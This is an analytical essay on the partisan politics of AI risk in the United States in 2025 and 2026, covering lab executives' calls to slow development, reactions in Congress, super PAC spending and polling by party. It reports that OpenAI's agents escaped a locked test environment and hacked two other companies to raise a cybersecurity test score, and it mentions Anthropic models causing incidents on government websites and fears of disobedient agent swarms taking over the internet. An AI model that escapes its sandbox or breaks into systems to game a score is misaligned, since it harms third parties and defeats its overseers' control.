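On 22 October 2025, the day after Amodei's reply to Sacks, the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that brought together the movement on the right and the older one among scientists. It called for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Other signatories included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised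 the Vatican on AI.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the one-sentence warning of 2023, but neither they nor Musk signed the call to ban superintelligence, which their companies were trying to build. Bannon and Hinton could both support the ban without agreeing on why superintelligence was dangerous, or on anything else.

### Politics and positions on AI risk compared

The table compares the politics of eight prominent people with their positions on AI risk. Hinton told *The Guardian* in May 2023 that he was a socialist. LeCun has not prominently supported any candidate, but he wrote on LinkedIn in March 2025 that the United States seemed set on destroying its public funding of research.

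| Person | Documented politics | Source | Position on AI risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Endorsed Trump in 2024 | Ma | Supported SB 1047 because of the risk to the public | Hetzner |
| Steve Bannon | Trump's chief strategist in 2017 | Office held | Wants a ban on superintelligence | *Statement on Superintelligence* |
| Marc Andreessen | Endorsed Trump in 2024 | Hetzner | Says AI is not a risk to fear | Toscano and Stone |
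| Peter Thiel | Backed Trump and Vance | Lichtenberg | Fears those who would stop AI more | Gizmodo |
| Dario Amodei | Supported Harris in 2024 | The Daily Wire | Signed the 2023 extinction statement | Center for AI Safety |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Calls himself a socialist | *The Guardian* | Supported SB 1047 | Hetzner |
| Reid Hoffman | Major donor to Democrats | 404 Media | Opposed SB 1047 | Astral Codex Ten |
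| Yann LeCun | Criticised cuts to research under Trump | His LinkedIn post | Opposed SB 1047 | Hetzner |

Of the four people who have worked for Trump or backed him, two have called for strong measures against AI risk and two have not. The other four divide in the same way, so knowing someone's politics would not help in guessing their position. But these eight are not a fair sample, because they are all famous and the selection favours variety. Judging by surveys of effective altruists, the left is probably much better represented than the right among less famous people who work on AI risk. Opposing SB 1047 is also only a rough sign of someone's views, because a person can take the danger seriously and still think the bill was badly written.

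Politics is a better guide to whom these people defend. In August 2024, Musk supported SB 1047 and Hoffman opposed it. In October 2025, Sacks attacked Anthropic for supporting SB 53, a much weaker law. Musk sided with Sacks, and Hoffman defended Anthropic. Both men took the side of their political allies, although their positions on SB 1047 would have suggested the opposite. Financial interests could explain this as well as politics, since Musk's company xAI competes with Anthropic and Hoffman's firm had a stake in Anthropic.

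Altman's position also changed with the government. Under Biden, he had asked for powerful AI models to be licensed, but in May 2025, under Trump, he told a Senate committee chaired by Cruz that requiring government approval before companies released them would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind, or been telling each set of politicians what they wanted to hear.

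## Calls for a slowdown and their reception in Washington in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all either called for slower AI development or backed someone who did. Politicians in both parties doubted their motives. Some Republicans accused them of spreading panic to win favourable rules, and some Democrats refused to trust billionaires with public safety. A few politicians in each party took the warnings seriously, including an ally of Donald Trump in a close Senate race. By early December Congress had passed no new AI law.

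### The Pentagon dispute

The year's first confrontation, between the Defense Department and Anthropic, concerned surveillance and weapons rather than AI risk. The department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis and simulation, and wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 27 February to drop the exceptions.

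The day before the deadline, Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune, 2026). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) also stressed his belief in using AI to defend democracies and pointed out that Anthropic had been the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove people from targeting decisions. Fortune suggested that the two sides may have been defining "surveillance" and "autonomous" differently. Anthropic complained that the latest contract wording would let the military ignore the safeguards whenever it liked.

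The administration's language was unusually personal. The Pentagon called Amodei a liar with a "God complex". Fortune reported that Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic and accused it of endangering troops, while Amodei told CBS News that the company was patriotic. In his post announcing the ban, Trump also called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". By contrast, a progressive commentator told Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, that Anthropic and Amodei deserved credit for opposing mass surveillance and "autonomous killer robots".

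In the dispute, Amodei accepted the loss of a large customer for a principle, which is some evidence that he would put other principles ahead of money too. But the dispute also gave Republicans a strong party cue against trusting him, from their own president, seven months before he asked the country to slow AI down. Neither side's arguments about surveillance bore on whether engineers could control a very capable AI system.

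### Rival political committees

AI companies and their investors were also spending heavily on the midterm elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, opposed most new rules on AI and got much of its money from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First, which supported regulation. Both networks backed candidates from both parties.

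The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis of official records by the news site The Intercept. Of that, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had written a bill to regulate AI. Bores was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress and lost to Micah Lasher in June. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

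This was a fight inside one party, like the one over California's SB 1047, so we can learn little from it about the partisan gap. But it gave critics of the labs a new argument. Each side in the dispute over regulation could now point to the millions of dollars behind the other, and voters who saw an advertisement about AI safety had good reason to ask who had paid for it.

### The employees' letter in July

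On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development around the world. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused training its models.

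A week later employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published a petition, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, that urged the American government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. They said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. A copy of the list of signatories, saved on 28 July as akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), contains 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the total at more than 1,200 two days later.

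Two of OpenAI's signatories compared their position to that of the atomic scientists. Leo Gao likened the coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Alex Zhao compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could make governments tolerate catastrophic risks. Like the members of James Franck's committee in 1945, both were warning about a technology they were helping to build.

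The employees had less to gain from the petition than their bosses did. Anyone with shares in an AI company might lose money if development slowed, but could also profit from rules that kept competitors out. Management also had some influence on the petition. Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, and that he had discussed the need to slow development with the White House.

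Part of the disagreement over the letter was about forecasts. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that opponents who want AI to go "fast" are imagining progress that is very quick by historical standards but much slower than many signatories expect. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually over decades can reasonably see a slowdown as wasteful, while someone who expects AI to surpass its makers within a few years will think it urgent. People can hold either position in good faith, whatever their party.

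### Amodei's call to pace development

Public alarm grew in early September after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction at more than 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI was now helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he thought showed what a swarm of disobedient agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars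 in damage.

He proposed three steps. First, frontier labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether the labs kept their promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other companies did.

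Amodei said that pacing did not mean stopping. He thought the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He considered the newer models worth studying and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, heeding his warning would do little harm to Anthropic's business, and listeners have less reason to believe he was speaking against his own interest.

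Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the general direction. Musk had backed Trump in 2024 and Amodei had backed Kamala Harris, so voters who judged warnings by the messenger's party could now hear much the same warning from supporters of either candidate.

### The first reactions in Washington

The support of a major Republican donor did not win over the president. Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Trump, speaking in Ireland the next day, blamed the new warnings on "a lot of negative forces" that were "bringing up things that won't happen". "Whoever wins AI wins," he said. Basu noted that it was unclear who the "negative forces" were, since the calls now came from the leaders of America's top labs. On Monday the president dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*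 (2026).

David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture in 2025, suggested that companies worried about the pace of AI could slow down on their own. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also said the labs did not need Congress to slow down. But he was less dismissive than Trump, and said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution". He wanted the president, congressional leaders and the heads of the labs to meet as soon as possible.

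Democrats were more eager to act but disagreed on what to do. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wanted to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. Senator Ruben Gallego preferred a bipartisan committee that could compel witnesses, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to submit its models to federal safety reviews. Barack Obama, who had played down the danger in 2016, was now privately urging Democrats to make AI a top priority.

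Some Republicans broke with Trump. Mike Rogers, the party's nominee for the Senate in Michigan and a Trump ally, said that Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Trump had denounced Amodei's company in February and dismissed the new warnings that same weekend. Rogers's statement shows that party members don't always follow their leader in rejecting a warning, but it is only one case. He was running in a swing state where he needed votes from outside his party, so his statement may reflect what he thought voters wanted more than what Amodei had persuaded him to believe.

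Josh Hawley, who had worked with Richard Blumenthal on AI since 2023, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack by its agents. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a narrower bill that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report the results. Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke at the same AI conference in Washington that week.

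Party therefore roughly predicted how politicians reacted, more reliably for leaders than for other members. Congress's general difficulty in passing laws mattered too. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive, told the Associated Press that Congress never did anything until it had "a holy heck moment". Rick Scott, a Republican senator, asked why anyone expected lawmakers to deal with AI when they hadn't even passed a budget.

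### Critics who saw a commercial motive

Several writers on the left wanted regulation but did not trust the companies to design it. Noah (2026), in the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, had just made a profit for two quarters in a row and boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf's main question was whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

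Wimbish and Dayen (2026) went further in the progressive magazine The American Prospect. Their article, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argued that the labs' finances might be the real reason for a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI were spending enormous sums on new models, and agreeing to train them less often would cut those costs without letting a rival overtake them. The article called the labs' plans to coordinate "cartelization" and said the government could use existing laws instead of panicking.

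The critics describe Anthropic's finances differently. Karpf described a profitable company protecting its lead, while Wimbish and Dayen described labs that needed relief from their spending. An agreed slowdown might benefit companies in either position, which makes the financial motive plausible but difficult to test. Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026, "given everything happening with safety", is just as ambiguous. It delayed a chance to raise money, but a company that expected investors to dislike its accounts might welcome a respectable reason to wait.

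As in 2023, the financial explanation applies mainly to executives and not to academics such as Hinton and Bengio.

Conservative critics had similar suspicions but favoured different remedies. Hallas (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner article *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* that critics saw the campaign as a way to sideline American companies that favoured open-source models. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026) objected, more practically, that Amodei's own argument explained why slowing down was nearly impossible. He had said that companies were racing one another and that authoritarian states must not get ahead, and both are reasons for everyone to keep going.

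### Whether a sincere company would slow down alone

Sacks's advice amounts to a test of sincerity. If Amodei and Altman really believe that AI is advancing too fast, they can slow their own companies, and asking for a law instead suggests that they want to restrain their competitors. The test works only if a sincere company would slow down alone. Axios compared the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both be better off cooperating, but each has a reason not to.

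The table gives invented scores for two kinds of company, from 1 (worst for the company) to 4 (best). The sincere company would most like everyone to slow down, whereas the competitive one would rather race ahead while its rival slows.

| The company | Its rival | Score for a sincere company | Score for a competitive company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Slows | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
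| Slows | Races | 1 | 1 |

Slowing alone is the worst result for both a sincere company and a competitive one, because the company loses customers and influence while its rival builds the dangerous system anyway. If the rival is racing, a sincere company will race too, even though it would prefer that both slowed down. Its refusal to slow alone is not evidence either way about its sincerity, because a competitive company would do the same.

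The sincere company will slow if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, because slowing is worth 1 + 3*p* to it and racing is worth 2 + *p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival slows. Inspectors who could confirm that the rival was keeping its word might therefore be enough to persuade the sincere company. The competitive company always scores one point more by racing, so it would sign an agreement and then break it. A penalty of two points for racing would make either company better off slowing, whatever its rival did. Amodei's outside evaluators would help a sincere company check that its rival was slowing, but only enforceable rules would make a competitive company slow.

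This answers the claim that a sincere company would already have stopped. Companies should still do what they can alone, because a real lab can slow down a little, and one that is ahead can do so without falling behind. Amodei has also long argued for a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on others to copy them. If he is right, a company that slows down alone should lead some rivals to do the same, and would be at less of a disadvantage than the table shows. Sacks could fairly ask for more proof of this kind, though he can't infer dishonesty from its absence.

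Foreign competitors make the problem harder, since an American law would not bind a Chinese lab. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that starting with domestic regulation and extending it abroad later may still be good. It suggests that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on.

The table also does not explain why anyone should trust the companies' own version of the rules, which is the more important question. It shows that a sincere company and a competitive one could both want a binding law, so asking for one does not reveal which kind a company is. The same is true of a conventional cartel, whose members all prefer high prices, are each tempted to undercut the others, and would all like somebody to enforce the agreement. Whether an agreement to slow AI protects the public or the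 companies depends on its terms, who writes them and who checks compliance.

### Growing distrust in October

On 29 September, two weeks after Trump called the campaign a conspiracy, the labs signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. Amodei, whose company Trump had banned from government work in February, attended a gathering with him at about the same time. Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that, despite the warm welcome, industry leaders were preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats.

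The goodwill did not last. On 8 October Anthropic told officials that its models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites, and it published an account the following evening, a Friday. Amodei had not mentioned the incidents at the September gathering. One official told Axios, "They were hiding the ball" (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*). Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies after finishing its reviews.

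Anthropic then caused more confusion with a draft AI safety bill that included federal preemption of state AI laws, a policy it had broadly opposed, and defined a catastrophic incident as one that caused at least 50 deaths. After a backlash, the company's head of public affairs retreated from parts of the bill. Important state laws, including California's, also define AI catastrophes by numbers of deaths, so the definition was less strange than it sounded. But Anthropic's change of position on preemption gave critics a reason to read its proposals closely instead of relying on its reputation for safety.

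Curi's article of 24 October was headlined "Washington's message to AI execs: please shut up". She wrote that politicians and their staff in both parties wanted the executives to stop alternating between promises of prosperity and predictions of doom, and simply build their products safely. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, had written to Amodei that month to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary". "Your instinct is to wreak havoc on the public SI [superintelligence] discourse," he wrote. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, thought no group was more out of touch with ordinary Americans than the AI industry.

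Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, was as distrustful as Moreno, but while Moreno thought Amodei was frightening people too much, Khanna thought Altman was not taking people's safety seriously enough. He said that executives such as Altman wanted the world to "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits, and added, "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe." Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wanted his party to attack the industry over its political money, its data centres and Trump's friendship with technology billionaires.

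Moreno complained about the effect of Amodei's words on the public. Whether they caused panic is a separate question from whether they were true, and if Moreno thought them false, he would have done better to explain why. Khanna's distrust does not weaken the case for regulation. If billionaires cannot be relied on to keep people safe, the government has a reason to set limits, which Amodei was also asking for.

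The official's complaint about hidden incidents was the most relevant to AI risk, because outsiders usually have to rely on a lab's own account of how its unreleased models behave. That account is less credible if the company seems to choose when to disclose bad news, whichever party its chief executive supports.

### The midterm results

In November the Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that anger over AI data centres had contributed to Democratic victories and that committees favouring faster AI development had struggled to turn their money into wins. Leading the Future had become more cautious before the election. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, though it still had $34 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributed the AI committees' change of tactics to a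 backlash from both parties.

The AI super PACs lost their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they had backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it is a rival of Leading the Future and had an interest in describing them that way.

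The most detailed count combines the committees of the AI and cryptocurrency industries, which together had spent $250 million. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published the morning after the vote, found that they had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called so far. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides of those races and $28.3 million on the winning ones. A longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026), explains that the committees could still advertise an impressive record because they went undefeated in races their candidates were always going to win. The Intercept had found in late October that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, so cryptocurrency money probably accounts for much of the spending White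 counted in competitive races.

These results are poor evidence of what voters thought about AI risk. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so many of the Republicans the AI committees supported might have lost anyway. Disputes over data centres are about electricity bills, land and water, and a voter can oppose a data centre without having heard of superintelligence. The committee that supported Bores had also lost its most expensive primary. The elections did show politicians that candidates could survive the industry's spending more easily than many had feared, and that being friendly to AI companies was not obviously a way to win votes.

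### The November proposals

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, the leaders of three frontier labs again called for limits within hours of one another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require companies building the most advanced models to assess the models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to develop the next one. The law would let the government block dangerous training or releases.

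Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He thought that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that companies could build it safely if they took enough care. He conceded that his own company has the most influence on others when it leads the industry, but that staying in the lead also speeds the industry up. A critic could reply that this theory justifies what any ambitious company would want to do anyway.

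In a memo, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. Labs would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. The two men wrote that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding. Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. Brockman co-wrote the memo even though he had helped to finance both Trump's political operation and the main super PAC against AI regulation, so his donations would probably have been a poor guide to his view of superintelligence.

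Anthropic had also done some of what Sacks had asked for in September. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. Six weeks is a long time in an industry where models improve every few months, but it is much less than the year or two that Amodei had said would make a real difference. The delay could mean that Anthropic will slow down a little alone and wants a law to go further, but it could also mean that the company wanted some evidence of good faith to show Congress.

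Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called the new plan regulatory capture because its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", whereas the many small businesses that adapt models for their own use could not. Critics had made the same argument about licences in 2023, and how strong it is depends on whom the law would cover. Amodei was proposing rules for frontier companies, and Congress could exempt small businesses, as California did in SB 53. Exempting them also has a drawback for safety advocates, who worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

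Other conservatives were unenthusiastic rather than hostile. In the *National Review* article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei was asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company, and that his proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". The reception was chillier in Washington than among Anthropic's competitors, whose leaders had themselves asked for limits on the same day. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

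Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the only agreement was the voluntary one, which had no real means of enforcement. The Democrats' victory may bring more bills to a vote in 2027. But Basu warned in September that, whoever won, the parties were unlikely to reach a consensus before early 2029, and that Trump could veto anything Congress passed.

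## What polls show about party differences over AI risk

By the autumn of 2026, politicians in Washington had split roughly by party over the labs' warnings, but their voters were less divided. In polls from 2025 and 2026, Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answers about how worrying or risky AI was. They disagreed more about how far to regulate it, and most about which politicians would regulate it well. A poll in late September suggests they may also have begun to diverge on the pace of development.

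Most of these polls measure general unease about AI rather than views on AI risk. Someone who says they are "more concerned than excited" about AI may be thinking of their job, their children or their electricity bill.

### Concern about AI since 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, ran one of the first large American surveys on AI in 2018 and published it in 2019. Of 2,000 adults, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Support was higher among men, graduates and people with high incomes. Twelve percent expected an extremely bad outcome, possibly human extinction, from machines that could do nearly all paid work better than a typical person.

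Pew Research Center, which pays for its own surveys, has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share rose to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

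By 2025 the two parties had drawn level. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, the reverse of the pattern on climate change. In 2021 only 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By 2023 the figures were 46% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans, a gap of 13 points. In June 2025 they were 51% and 50%. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.)

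Between 2023 and 2025, concern about AI fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 5 among Democrats, while the national average fell by only 2.

Concern about AI therefore became less polarised between 2023 and 2025. But a single result of 51% and 50% doesn't show whether the parties will stay about equally concerned or whether the party that was less concerned in 2023 will become the more concerned one.

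### Confidence in government regulation

Between 2024 and 2026, Democrats became more likely than Republicans to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats held that view, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Confidence in AI companies moved the same way, though less sharply.

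Democrats probably still had faith in regulation itself. Anderson and Bishop also describe a Pew survey from March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, that asked about three regulators. Only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, but 54% trusted the European Union. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and about a third trusted the EU. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China. People were judging who would do the regulating, and in the United States that was now an administration Democrats opposed.

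### How the gap depends on the question

Other pollsters found party gaps ranging from about 1 point to 65. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults, funded by the university's alumni research foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026) reports a poll of 1,604 citizens for *The Economist*. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center hired the research company SSRS to interview 1,330 citizens for *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation.

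| What respondents said | Source of the figures | Date of poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be at least somewhat risky for society | Eom and colleagues | October 2025 | 85.2% | 84.2% | 1 |
| AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited | Anderson and Bishop | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov | 29 May to 1 June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
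| They would support a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release | Miami Herald | June 2026 | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | February to March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on AI regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center | February to March 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 |

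Small differences between the rows mean little, because the polls span a year and use different methods. Some pollsters recruit people at random, while others use volunteers who signed up to answer surveys. Even a single pollster's results vary. In early May, YouGov found that 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, but three weeks later 65% said so in response to a similar question.

The large differences are real, though, because they also appear within a single survey. In the Annenberg survey of February and March, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, a gap of 7 points. In the same survey, the parties were 24 points apart on whether the government had regulated AI too little and 65 points apart on Harris and Trump.

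The gap between the parties grows as questions move from the technology towards politics. The question of whether AI is risky doesn't mention government, and the parties agree closely on it even at high levels of concern. In the Wisconsin survey, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. Questions about regulation also involve the old dispute over the size of government. Whether "the government" has done too little is also a question about Trump's record, which gives his supporters a reason to say no. State legislators showed much the same pattern in 2021 and 2022, with nearly equal concern about AI's risks and a wide gap on formal regulation.

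The proposal for a formal review lies between these extremes, perhaps because the question was about a future policy and not about anyone's performance. The timing may also have helped. On 2 June, eight days before the poll began, Trump had signed an order asking developers to submit models voluntarily for a security review, so Republicans could back a review without feeling that they were opposing the president. The institute's interest in the result is a reason to be cautious about the overall level of support, but it is less clear why that would distort the difference between the parties.

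### Why 65 points is a large gap

On the question about Harris and Trump, the party gap over AI regulation was very large, at 65 points. That is slightly larger than the gap Gallup found in 2026 on whether humans are the main cause of climate change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked the question about eight policy areas, said that AI regulation stood out for its "relative lack of polarization", but this is true only in comparison with the other seven. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

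The question mostly measures how people feel about Harris and Trump, since a Democrat who has never thought about AI can still answer with confidence. The more telling result is that 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said Harris would have done about the same as Trump, compared with between 6% and 12% on immigration, the economy and inflation. Most people in each party still preferred their own candidate, but the matching 22% figures may be why some accounts describe AI regulation as an issue with almost no partisan divide.

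In other polls, too, neither party has a large lead on AI. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April to choose between the parties, 51% said that Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans. When the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC allowed other answers in September, only 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither.

### Annenberg's second wave

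The Annenberg Public Policy Center re-interviewed the same people, which is a better way to detect change than comparing results from different pollsters. It interviewed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, including 93% of those from the earlier wave, and repeated several questions word for word. The party figures in the table come from its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| What respondents said | Democrats, spring | Republicans, spring | Gap | Democrats, summer | Republicans, summer | Gap |
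|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI's effect on the United States will be negative | 45% | 38% | 7 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| They oppose new data centres in their area | 57% | 39% | 18 | 69% | 54% | 15 |

The gaps between the parties did not widen on any of these questions, and most of the changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The exception is opposition to data centres, which rose by about 12 points overall in four months. It rose at least as much among Republicans as among Democrats, although Trump wanted the centres built. This is not a direct measure of views on AI risk, but it shows that Republicans can turn against part of the AI industry even while a Republican president supports it.

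This second wave ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed the attack by its agents and eight weeks before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. It therefore measured opinion just before AI risk became a leading story in national politics.

### The autumn polls

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The gap between the parties was 22 points, compared with 5 points in YouGov's June poll. AP-NORC ran its poll from 24 to 28 September, about two weeks after Amodei's essay and Trump's dismissal of the campaign as a "conspiracy".

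If the change is real, it is the clearest sign so far of issue polarisation over AI. It could instead come from the pollsters' methods, because AP-NORC recruits its panel at random while YouGov weights a panel of volunteers, and the two may sort independents differently. Chance is a less likely explanation, since a rough calculation from the two sample sizes suggests it could produce a difference of about 10 points between the two gaps, but not easily 17. People who were unsure don't explain the change either, because 94% of Republicans in YouGov's poll already said either "too quickly" or "about the right pace", leaving few to move into the second group. The same question asked by one pollster before and after September would show whether the change is real.

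The overall figure again barely moved. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of adults in February said AI was advancing too quickly. YouGov found 65% in June and AP-NORC 64% in September.

Despite the 22-point gap over speed, the same AP-NORC poll found broad agreement on the aim closest to preventing an AI catastrophe. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow notes that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said so. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats were more likely to stress environmental harm.

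A Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 7 October found that most voters wanted new AI regulations and thought that Trump's administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). The question covered both Trump and Congress, so Republicans could agree without criticising the president alone.

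### Questions about extinction

Pollsters who ask about human extinction get very different answers depending on how they put the question.

| What the pollster asked | Poll | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Whether there is a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% said there was |
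| Whether everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence | YouGov for *The Economist*, May to June 2026 | 22% agreed, 50% disagreed |
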